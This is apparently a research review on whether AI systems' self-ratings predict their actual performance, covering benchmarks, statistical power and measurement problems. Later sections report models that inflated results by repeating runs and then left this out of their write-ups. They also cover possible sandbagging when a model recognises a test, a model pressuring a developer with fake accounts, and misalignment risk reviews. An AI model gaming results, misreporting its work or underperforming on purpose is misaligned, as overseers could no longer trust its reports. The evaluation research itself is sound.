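However, self-rated health became accepted because it added to the information in medical records. A model that only repeats its record has no incremental validity over it, and a user could read the record instead. To answer this objection, a model would have to use its record to predict new results better than an outsider could. Blandfort and Pawar's models did not, so the objection holds for supplied records so far.

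It is weaker against trained judgements. Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems came from three sources that differed greatly in difficulty, so a model could have chosen well just by recognising the source and giving all its problems the same rating, like a scoreboard with one score per exam. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's decisions among problems from the same source. Macro F1 fell by 3.4 to 9.6 points (out of 100) across the six models, so the original decisions must have reflected differences between individual problems.

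These judgements can be useful even if they mostly reflect how hard a problem is for any AI system. Qwen3-1.7B solved 60% of the mathematics problems on its own, and a much larger model solved 86%. When the trained Qwen model chose which problems to pass to the larger model, the pair solved 73%, compared with 65% when it passed the same number at random. Past scores alone could not have guided those choices, because they don't cover problems the model hasn't tried.

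## Do systems that rate themselves higher perform better?

People who rate their health higher live longer on average. The equivalent claim for AI systems is that systems with higher ratings of their own ability do better on tasks they haven't seen. The few studies with usable data show no clear relationship, but they cover so few systems that they could easily have missed a relationship as strong as the one between people's self-ratings and their abilities.

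### A self-efficacy questionnaire

Jackson and colleagues used a ten-statement questionnaire that, like the health question, could be answered with no particular task in mind. The ten models' totals varied widely, but all ten then answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly.

A test that nobody fails can't validate a rating. The formula for a correlation shows why:

*r* = covariance of ratings and results ÷ (standard deviation of ratings × standard deviation of results)

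If every model scores 100%, the scores have a standard deviation of 0 and a covariance of 0 with anything, so the correlation formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A mortality study would have the same problem if nobody died during it. Perfect scores also don't show that the models were equally able. There were only three questions of each kind, and a model that is right 80% of the time would get all three right about half the time.

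Some models also rated themselves very differently after doing a task, although models gave nearly identical answers when the same prompt was repeated. Qwen3-30B's total rose from 10 with no task to 30 after the three mathematics questions, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 29 to 19. Across the ten models, the correlation between the totals in these two conditions works out at about 0.06, so a model that rated itself above the others in one condition was hardly more likely to do so in the other.

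The wording of the statements may explain some of this, since they were written for people and refer to effort, coping and staying calm. Qwen3-30B's output included an objection that "effort" did not apply to it, whereas GPT-5's output treated the word as meaning processing a problem. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model trained not to describe itself in human terms may score low for that reason alone. The models' average of 23.6, compared with 29.6 for people, is therefore not good evidence that they are modest about their abilities.

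For a harder test of mathematics, they cite another study's results on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A Gemini model did best, although Gemini had the lowest self-rating after the mathematics questions. Grok had the highest self-rating but scored below 5%. These are two selected cases, and the other study may have tested different versions of the models.

### Self-ratings in 20 subjects

Yin and colleagues' LADDER benchmark provides better data because the 18 models tested on it differ widely in accuracy. Each model attempted 50 sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions drawn from 20 subjects. Another AI model played a user who was an expert in three of the subjects and reacted to each answer.

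The benchmark compares estimates of a model's accuracy in each subject at five levels of information. It scores them with a measure called Capability Boundary Fidelity:

score = 1 − average absolute gap between estimated and actual accuracy

A score of 0.85 means the estimates were wrong by 15 percentage points on average. The table gives the scores for three of the models.

| Information used | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
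|---|---|---|---|
| None (50% for every subject) | 0.570 | 0.562 | 0.740 |
| Subject names | 0.858 | 0.316 | 0.670 |
| Past questions and user reactions | 0.844 | 0.414 | 0.732 |
| Count of correct answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy figures supplied to the model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second row shows the models' unaided self-ratings. They beat the constant guess of 50% for 14 of the 18 models, but this is a low standard, since 50% is a very poor guess for a model that gets 90% right. The four exceptions included the three weakest models, whose accuracy was closest to 50%.

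Fifteen of the 18 models made worse estimates when given past conversations than when given the subject names alone. The users in these conversations were often polite instead of informative. When Qwen-Plus gave a wrong answer about how many Americans value a free press, the user thanked it and called the information reassuring. Under Yin and colleagues' strict rules for classifying reactions, users clearly confirmed or rejected only 5% to 16% of each model's answers.

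Models could estimate their accuracy much better when they had a complete and correct record of their answers. In a separate experiment with 398 questions, three models read whether each of their answers had been right and then estimated their accuracy by subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was wrong by only half a percentage point on average, although its unaided estimates were the worst of all 18 models. GPT-5.5 was wrong by about one point and Qwen2.5-7B by 16.5 points. Models only had to copy to get the perfect scores in the last row of the table.

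The scores in the main experiment understate how well models can estimate their own accuracy. A session had only two or three questions per subject, so a model's accuracy in a session depended heavily on luck. If a model's long-run accuracy is 80%, even an estimate of 80% will differ from its score on two questions by 26 percentage points on average.

### Overall level and differences among subjects

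Yin and colleagues report two kinds of error in a model's self-ratings. Signed bias is the error in the overall level, and it is positive when the model overrates itself. Domain-shape error is the error in the differences among subjects. A model that rates itself 20 points too high in every subject has a bias of +20 points and a shape error of 0.

Most models could predict little about their strengths and weaknesses from the subject names. A model that gives the same figure for every subject has a shape error equal to the average distance between its subject accuracies and their mean. When Yin and colleagues combined all of each model's sessions, five of the 18 models had a smaller shape error than this constant estimate, twelve had a larger one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same. The comparison penalizes models that rank the subjects correctly but exaggerate the differences between them.

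In their held-out test, they used results on the first four questions in each subject to predict accuracy on the next four. The table gives each predictor's average error, in percentage points, for the six models. All six are from the Qwen family and could use tools to answer the questions.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in that subject | Model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.0 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
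| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 16.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.6 | 17.1 | 21.7 |

Qwen3-4B was the only model whose own estimate predicted its scores better than its overall accuracy did, and its record in the subject predicted them better still. Most of the other differences were small, and no predictor could have done much better. Even someone who knew that a model's true accuracy was 70% would miss its score on four questions by about 19 points on average.

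This experiment tested whether a self-rating can replace a short test. It did not test whether adding the self-rating to the test results would improve the prediction (incremental validity).

### The comparison between 18 models

Yin and colleagues don't report whether models that rate themselves higher are more accurate, but their figures can be used to check this roughly. Bias is the average estimate minus the average accuracy, so adding it to a model's accuracy gives its average self-rating. Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 60.6% and a bias of 25.1 points, so its average self-rating was about 86%. This is approximate because the published accuracy covers all questions together, while the bias is averaged over subjects within sessions.

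| Model | Average self-rating (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 93% | 82.2% |
| GLM-5 | 92% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 91% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 85% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 93.0% |
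| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 67% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 41.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 57% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 92.8% |

The nine models with the highest self-ratings had an average accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 80.9% for the other nine. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy was 0.09. In pairs of models with different accuracies, the more accurate one rated itself higher 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

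This result depends heavily on which models are included. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier. Its average of 25% and its shape error suggest that it answered "25%" for every subject, which is the expected score from guessing on four-option questions. The prompt called for estimates "without any interaction history or task outcomes", and DeepSeek may have interpreted this as an instruction to assume no knowledge. The table shows how the correlation changes without DeepSeek and without the three models whose accuracy was below 62%.

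| Models included | Number | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 0.09 | −0.39 to 0.54 |
| Without DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 |
| Also without the three weakest | 14 | −0.29 | −0.71 to 0.29 |

Without DeepSeek, the correlation is similar to the average for people's self-rated abilities. But this depends on the weakest models, two of which also rated themselves low. Among the remaining 14 models, those with higher self-ratings were somewhat less accurate. None of the three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, and choosing one after seeing all of them would be misleading.

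The data have other weaknesses. An average of 20 subject estimates is only a substitute for a single overall judgement. Yin and colleagues could score fewer than half of the answers each Claude model attempted, so the accuracy figures for those models may not be representative.

Eight of the models also rated themselves on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The correlations between average self-rating and accuracy were about 0.05 and 0.16, respectively. With only eight models, these correlations are weak evidence on their own.

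The same eight models took both versions of the exam. Their accuracy on one had a correlation of about 0.97 with their accuracy on the other, so their ranking hardly changed. Their self-ratings on the two versions had a correlation of about −0.5, or −0.2 without DeepSeek, which rated itself at 25% on the first exam and 86% on the second. The exams did not cover identical subjects, but self-ratings that reflected a model's general ability should have agreed much better.

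### One forecast for a whole test

Cash and colleagues collected score forecasts, which are closer to a global self-rating than an average of subject estimates is. Their university quiz had 30 questions about facts that weren't available online. The table gives average scores over 100 runs.

| Chatbot | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
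| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 |

Across the four chatbots, the correlation between forecast and score was about 0.07 in this quiz and −0.05 in the trivia game. With only four, the confidence interval for each correlation covers nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

Blandfort and Pawar also had models forecast their own results, but they compared conditions within each model, not across models. Other researchers have models forecast a different model's benchmark scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a model receives a description of a test and the name of the model that took it, then estimates the score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* instead gives the forecaster the target model's other scores and five examples from comparable models. In one version, neutral labels replace the names of the models and benchmarks, so the forecaster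 can't rely on their reputations.

Researchers could adapt these methods to self-ratings by asking a model to forecast its own score and asking several other models to forecast that score from the same information. If the model's own forecast were no better than the others, it would have no incremental validity over them.

### How many systems a study needs

A correlation of about 0.3 is a reasonable target for an AI self-rating, because that is the average for people's ratings of their own abilities. To detect a correlation of *r* at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success, a study needs about this many independent systems:

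number of systems = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(*r*)]² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Arctanh converts a correlation to a scale on which chance errors are about the same size whatever the correlation is. For *r* = 0.3, arctanh(*r*) is 0.31 and the required sample is 85 systems. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29.

A study of only 18 systems would have about a 22% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. It could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.62 or higher, roughly as strong as the best results for people judging their own competence in a language. The comparison of 18 models is therefore evidence against a very strong relationship, but it can't distinguish a moderate one from none.

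Researchers would have to find enough models that differ in ability and come from separate developers. Asking each model more questions wouldn't make up for having too few models.

### Related models

The 18 models come from seven families. Six are Qwen models, and three each come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may have similar abilities and describe themselves similarly. If so, a second model from the same family adds less information than a model from another developer.

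If models in a family resemble each other in both their self-ratings and their accuracy, the effective number of systems is approximately:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *s* × *a*]

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the average family size (counted once for each model, so that large families have more weight), and *s* and *a* are the within-family correlations in self-rating and in accuracy. For these 18 models, *m* is about 3.6. If *s* and *a* were both 0.7, the 18 models would provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but any such similarity within families makes the true confidence intervals wider than those in the table.

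Averaging the models within each family gives a correlation of 0.44, but with seven families the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.90. This treats families as independent, which may not be true either, since developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) overstates its evidence that less accurate models are more confident. The study tested 12 models on 1,965 medical questions in five specialties and reported a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence, with a *p*-value of 0.001. GPT-4o, for example, got 74% right with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B got 46% right with an average confidence of 76%.

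A correlation of −0.40 among 12 models can't have a *p*-value that low. The *p*-value fits 60 data points, one for each model in each specialty, and Omar and colleagues say they calculated correlations across both models and specialties. But a model that is overconfident in surgery will probably be overconfident in psychiatry too, so its five results are not independent. With one average per model, the correlation is similar, at −0.43, but the *p*-value rises to about 0.17. The study also measured confidence in individual answers, and the correlation uses average confidence on correct answers only. The result suggests that higher confidence may not mean higher accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the two are inversely related.

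Comparing models within one family avoids some differences in how developers train their models to describe themselves. OpenAI's three models in LADDER rated themselves in the order of their accuracy, but three models would do so by chance one time in six. On MMLU-Pro, the most accurate of the three gave itself the lowest rating. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which are in the same family, were both about 95% accurate, but one rated itself at 92% and the other at 57%.

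### Restricted range

A correlation is harder to find among systems of similar ability. Ten of the 18 models in LADDER scored between 88% and 96%, so their self-ratings had only small differences to predict. The self-efficacy study had a more severe version of this problem.

The standard formula for restricted range shows the size of the effect. If *r* is the correlation in the full range of systems and *u* is the standard deviation of ability in the sample divided by the standard deviation in the full range, then:

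correlation in the sample = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Removing DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three weakest models cuts the standard deviation of accuracy roughly in half, from 15.3 to 7.4 points. Halving the standard deviation would reduce a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.16, and a study would need more than 300 independent systems to detect that reliably. With 14 models, a true correlation of 0.16 could easily appear as −0.29 by chance, although a narrower range of accuracy can't by itself turn a positive correlation negative.

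Adding weak models would widen the range, but it could also make the test too easy. A self-rating that separates an old 7-billion-parameter model from a current leading one is of little use, because nobody needs a self-rating to tell them apart. A better solution is to use tasks hard enough to separate models a user might choose between.

### Whether models use the same scale

Even a large study could fail if models use the rating scale differently. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to detect people who deny all their problems or exaggerate them. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, they chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct.

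Four of the models gave answers that Cacioli considers uninterpretable. Qwen 80B Think kept 97% of its wrong answers, so keeping an answer was almost no evidence that the answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw its right answers and keep its wrong ones. On 37% of the questions it got right, it withdrew its answer but also bet that the answer was correct. It may have misunderstood either the question about withdrawing or the one about betting, in which case its ratings would reflect the wording more than its ability.

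Among the other 16 models, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18, so most models' choices gave some useful information about whether their answers were correct. But the models differed in how readily they withdrew answers in general, which can hide real differences in ability when researchers compare them. The correlation between how often a model kept its wrong answers and its accuracy was 0.36, which was not statistically significant with 20 models.

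A model's style can also depend on when it is asked. Cacioli found that decisions made before and after answering gave inconsistent results on these checks in 12 of the 20 models. When Jackson and colleagues asked models whether they were sure of their self-efficacy scores, Gemma 3 27B lowered the total it had given after the summarising task from 21 to 10 over three follow-up questions. It had received no new information about its performance, so it may have been deferring to the person asking.

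A question that describes the tasks, the scoring and the tools available would leave less room for interpretation. Researchers could also word the question in several ways and check whether the models' ratings stay in the same order. If the order changes with the wording, as it apparently did between the two versions of the exam, adding more models won't make the ratings valid.

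## What happens when the outcome is hard to measure

Researchers need a trustworthy measure of performance as well as enough systems to compare. Health researchers could use death, which official records capture regardless of how people rate their health. No such record exists for an AI system's ability. The score a system gets depends on which tasks researchers choose, which tools they provide, how long they let it work and how they grade the results.

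Psychologists call this the criterion problem, and they know it best from hiring. To find out whether a hiring test picks good employees, they need a measure of good work, but the available measures, such as sales figures and supervisors' ratings, all have faults. In the 1940s the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for everything that makes someone a success in a job, which nobody can measure in full. Sales figures leave out how a salesperson treats colleagues, a fault psychologists call deficiency. They also suffer from contamination, which means they reflect things unrelated to skill, such as how rich the salesperson's district is.

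Deficiency and random error in the outcome measure usually make a good self-rating look worse than it is. Contamination can also make a worthless self-rating look good if the same irrelevant influence affects both the rating and the outcome.

### Set-ups and marking

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the set-up. According to ARC Prize, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard one. If the model had forecast 85%, its forecast would have been about 15 points too low in the adapted set-up and about 15 points too high in the standard one.

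The ranking of the models can change too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. The table shows how many each agent solved.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
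| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

DeepSeek did better than GLM with web search and slightly worse without it, so a self-rating that put DeepSeek ahead would have been right only with search. Each agent attempted the full set only once per set-up, so chance could explain the reversal. GLM's lower score came largely from one early sign error that spread through a series of linked problems.

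Errors in the answer key caused a less obvious difficulty. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the reference solutions. After the physicists corrected the solutions, Astra's answers turned out to be right. If five wrong solutions had stayed in the key, a model that correctly expected to solve 98% of the problems would have scored 88% and looked overconfident. Such errors count only against models good enough to find the right answer, so they also shrink the measured gap between strong and weak models.

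Many benchmarks may have undiscovered faults. The research group Epoch AI reviews benchmarks for quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its latest results in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI had verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

A test can also become too easy. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Like the perfect scores in the self-efficacy study, scores this high leave almost no difference between the best models for a self-rating to predict. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

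### Memorised answers and recognised tests

AI researchers use "contamination" more narrowly than psychologists do, to mean test material that appears in a model's training data. In the physics study, the agents did almost as well without web search, although many problems depended on formulas missing from the prompts. The models had apparently memorised much of the research literature, and they could apply that knowledge to new problems too.

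Leaked answers are more of a problem, because they raise a model's score on one test without making it better at anything else. An accurate self-rating would then look too low. Chandra and colleagues know of no public source for the answers, but they can't rule out a leak, because some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving the problems.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into accepting harmful code. The institute and Anthropic both considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about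 whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

A model can easily recognise a questionnaire as a test. It could describe itself as careful in the questionnaire, act carefully in a test it also recognised, and be careless in ordinary use. The self-rating would then predict the test result but not the model's behaviour in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, and its score would then understate its ability.

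### How random error hides a real relationship

Psychologists use the term attenuation for the way random error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose a perfectly reliable self-rating has a true correlation of 0.5 with some trait, and human ratings of the trait have a reliability of 0.31, the lowest figure in Contreras's study. The observed correlation would be about 0.5 × √0.31, or 0.28. A study would then need about 99 independent systems to detect the relationship reliably, instead of the 29 it would need if the human ratings were also perfectly reliable.

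Collecting more human ratings reduces the error. If the extra ratings are as good as the first ones, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of *k* times as many:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability]

With nine times as many ratings, a reliability of 0.31 would rise to 0.80 and the observed correlation would rise to 0.45. A typical model's score in Contreras's study came from 37 ratings, so each model would need about 330 ratings.

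Researchers can also correct a correlation afterwards by dividing it by the square root in the first formula. This makes the estimate larger but widens the confidence interval by the same factor. With a reliability of 0.31, a margin of error of 0.4 would become 0.7.

Neither remedy removes a bias that the raters share. If they all mistake long answers for helpful ones, using nine times as many raters will make the average rating more consistent but no less biased toward long answers.

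### Self-descriptions compared with human ratings

Earlier studies had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires did not predict their behaviour, but those questionnaires were written for people. The models might have had accurate views of themselves that questions about human personality couldn't reveal. Contreras therefore based all 300 items on the habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models came from 17 developers.

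The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three AI judges rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across models.

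| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Measurement error can't explain a figure this low, because four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for error in both measures.

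Guardedness is the clearest case, because human ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the AI judges. The models differed in how guarded they were, but their self-reports didn't reflect this. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, or 0.71 after correction, although the confidence interval for the uncorrected figure included zero. But self-reports of verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote, with a correlation of 0.12.

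Contreras's evidence has limits. Only four of the 20 requests targeted each trait, and some of the 25 models are related, which makes the effective sample smaller. The study also measured habits, which researchers need raters to judge, rather than ability, which they can often test automatically. But it compared different systems, as the health studies compared different people, and found at most a weak relationship.

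On some items, models rated how far they agreed with a statement, and on others they chose what they would do in a described situation. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, even when Contreras had written both to measure the same habit.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models' self-descriptions can be consistent with each other but predict little about their replies. They gave eight open models pairs of questionnaires about values and personality. They also measured how likely each model was to produce various replies to real users' questions, using replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. A model's traits ranked similarly on two questionnaires about the same subject, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The correlations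 between questionnaires and replies averaged only 0.11 to 0.31.

It is often obvious what a questionnaire item measures, so a model can recognise related items and answer them alike. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. The questionnaires did help predict which replies people identified with, so the weak results for models aren't simply due to the two methods measuring unrelated things.

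### How a shared bias can make a rating look valid

On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose developers train some models more heavily than others to adopt an eager, helpful manner, and that this manner has no connection with how well a model meets users' needs. The heavily trained models describe themselves as more responsive. AI judges reward both quality and manner, while people respond to quality but make random errors:

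- self-rating = manner
- AI judge's rating = quality + manner
- human rating = quality + random error

If quality, manner and error are independent and vary equally, the self-rating has a correlation of 0.71 with the AI judge's rating and 0 with the human rating. The self-rating correlates with the judge's rating only because both depend on manner. The judge seems trustworthy because its rating has a correlation of 0.50 with the human rating, but that correlation comes only from quality, which the self-rating doesn't reflect.

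Adding more AI judges wouldn't reveal the problem if they all gave extra credit for the same manner. Their scores would agree, and averaging them wouldn't reduce the bias.

Contreras's result is suggestive but not firm. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), even without adjusting for the number of comparisons in the study. If a single quality explained all the ratings, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should have been at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models that could be chance. The source of any bias is also unknown. Adjusting for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the replies didn't remove the agreement between self-reports and AI judges.

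Researchers can guard against this by choosing an outcome whose errors are unrelated to the self-rating. Automatic tests of computer code work well because they give the same result however a program's author describes it. Without such an outcome, researchers can describe only how models present themselves. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) limits its claims in this way, citing Contreras's results.

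### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for conditions that would make self-reports more predictive. They thought earlier studies might have failed by asking about broad traits, which predict particular actions weakly even in people. They compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about the exact behaviour they would test, such as how carefully a model intended to play a particular card game.

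The 11 models completed four tasks, which measured risk-taking, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty in stating and revising confidence, and implicit bias. Each model did each task about 54 times under different settings and instructions. The table gives the average correlation between the specific self-reports and behaviour, first within one conversation and then across separate ones.

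| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, about the same as for people. For the best personality traits, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.07. But a model that can still see its answers may act to match them. With separate conversations, which are closer to ordinary use, Kocielnik and colleagues no longer found a positive relationship distinguishable from zero in nine of the 11 models.

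The researchers then compared matched runs in the two kinds of conversation to check whether the behaviour itself was stable. The correlation was 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty and −0.02 for sycophancy. A model's sycophancy depended so much on the conversation that no self-report from another conversation could have predicted it. Sycophancy was therefore an unreliable criterion, even though they had measured it accurately.

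For implicit bias, the relationship between self-report and behavior was stable but reversed. A model was more likely to make stereotyped associations in the runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. Someone who had measured this pattern could still predict behavior from the self-report by inverting it.

In most cases, assigning the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but it didn't restore the link between those reports and the models' behaviour.

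The honesty result is encouraging for self-ratings of ability, because the task involved judging confidence. But these correlations compare runs of the same model, so they don't show that models with better self-reports behave better than others.

### Open-ended work

Researchers can grade a short programming task with automatic tests, but much of the work people want from AI systems has no answer key. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards for these jobs on average. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them, so high scores can exaggerate how well a model does real work.

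The choice between benchmarks and real work can also change which model looks better. When Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A self-rating that put Fable well ahead would have matched the hand grading but not the index.

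Using the models as graders wouldn't solve this. In the same tests, Epoch AI found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that overrates its work will tend to rate its ability highly for the same reason, so its self-rating and its grades could agree even if both were wrong.

A model's account of its own work can be just as misleading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

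On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. But both models reported inflated results, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The best of ten runs of a useless method is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Both models recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

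The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. A validation study that relied on the write-ups would have recorded two successes, and a high self-rating from either model would have looked accurate. Owen and Bye discovered the problems only by checking the experiments themselves, which takes far more work than running an automatic test.

### Rare and severe failures

Some serious failures happen so rarely that a test may not record any. Suppose one system causes a serious accident in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and another in 1 of every 100,000. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the first has about a 90% chance of causing no accidents and the second about 99%. Both will probably finish without an accident, so the results can't show whether the systems' self-ratings of safety reflect the tenfold difference in risk.

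If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would have to resemble real use, and the researchers would have to notice every failure. Death is also uncommon in any one year, but health researchers could follow enough people to record thousands of deaths.

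Without enough failures to count, evaluators have to rely on indirect arguments. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

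Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. It still shows why a clean record is weak evidence that a model is right to rate itself as safe. A dangerous model that couldn't yet cause a catastrophe would have the same record.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes validating AI systems' self-reports on questions researchers can check before trusting them on questions researchers can't. The proposal was developed for questions about whether AI systems have experiences or desires that would make it morally important how they are treated. The same reasoning could apply to a system's ability at work that nobody can grade reliably.

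Perez and Long accept that models' current statements about their feelings are not good evidence, because models learn from text in which people describe feelings. They propose training a model on questions about itself with known answers, such as how accurately it can answer questions on a topic, or which part of a prompt most influenced its reply. Researchers would leave some categories of question out of training and test the model on those. If the model did well even on categories quite different from the ones used in training, researchers would have some reason to trust its answers about pain or desire.

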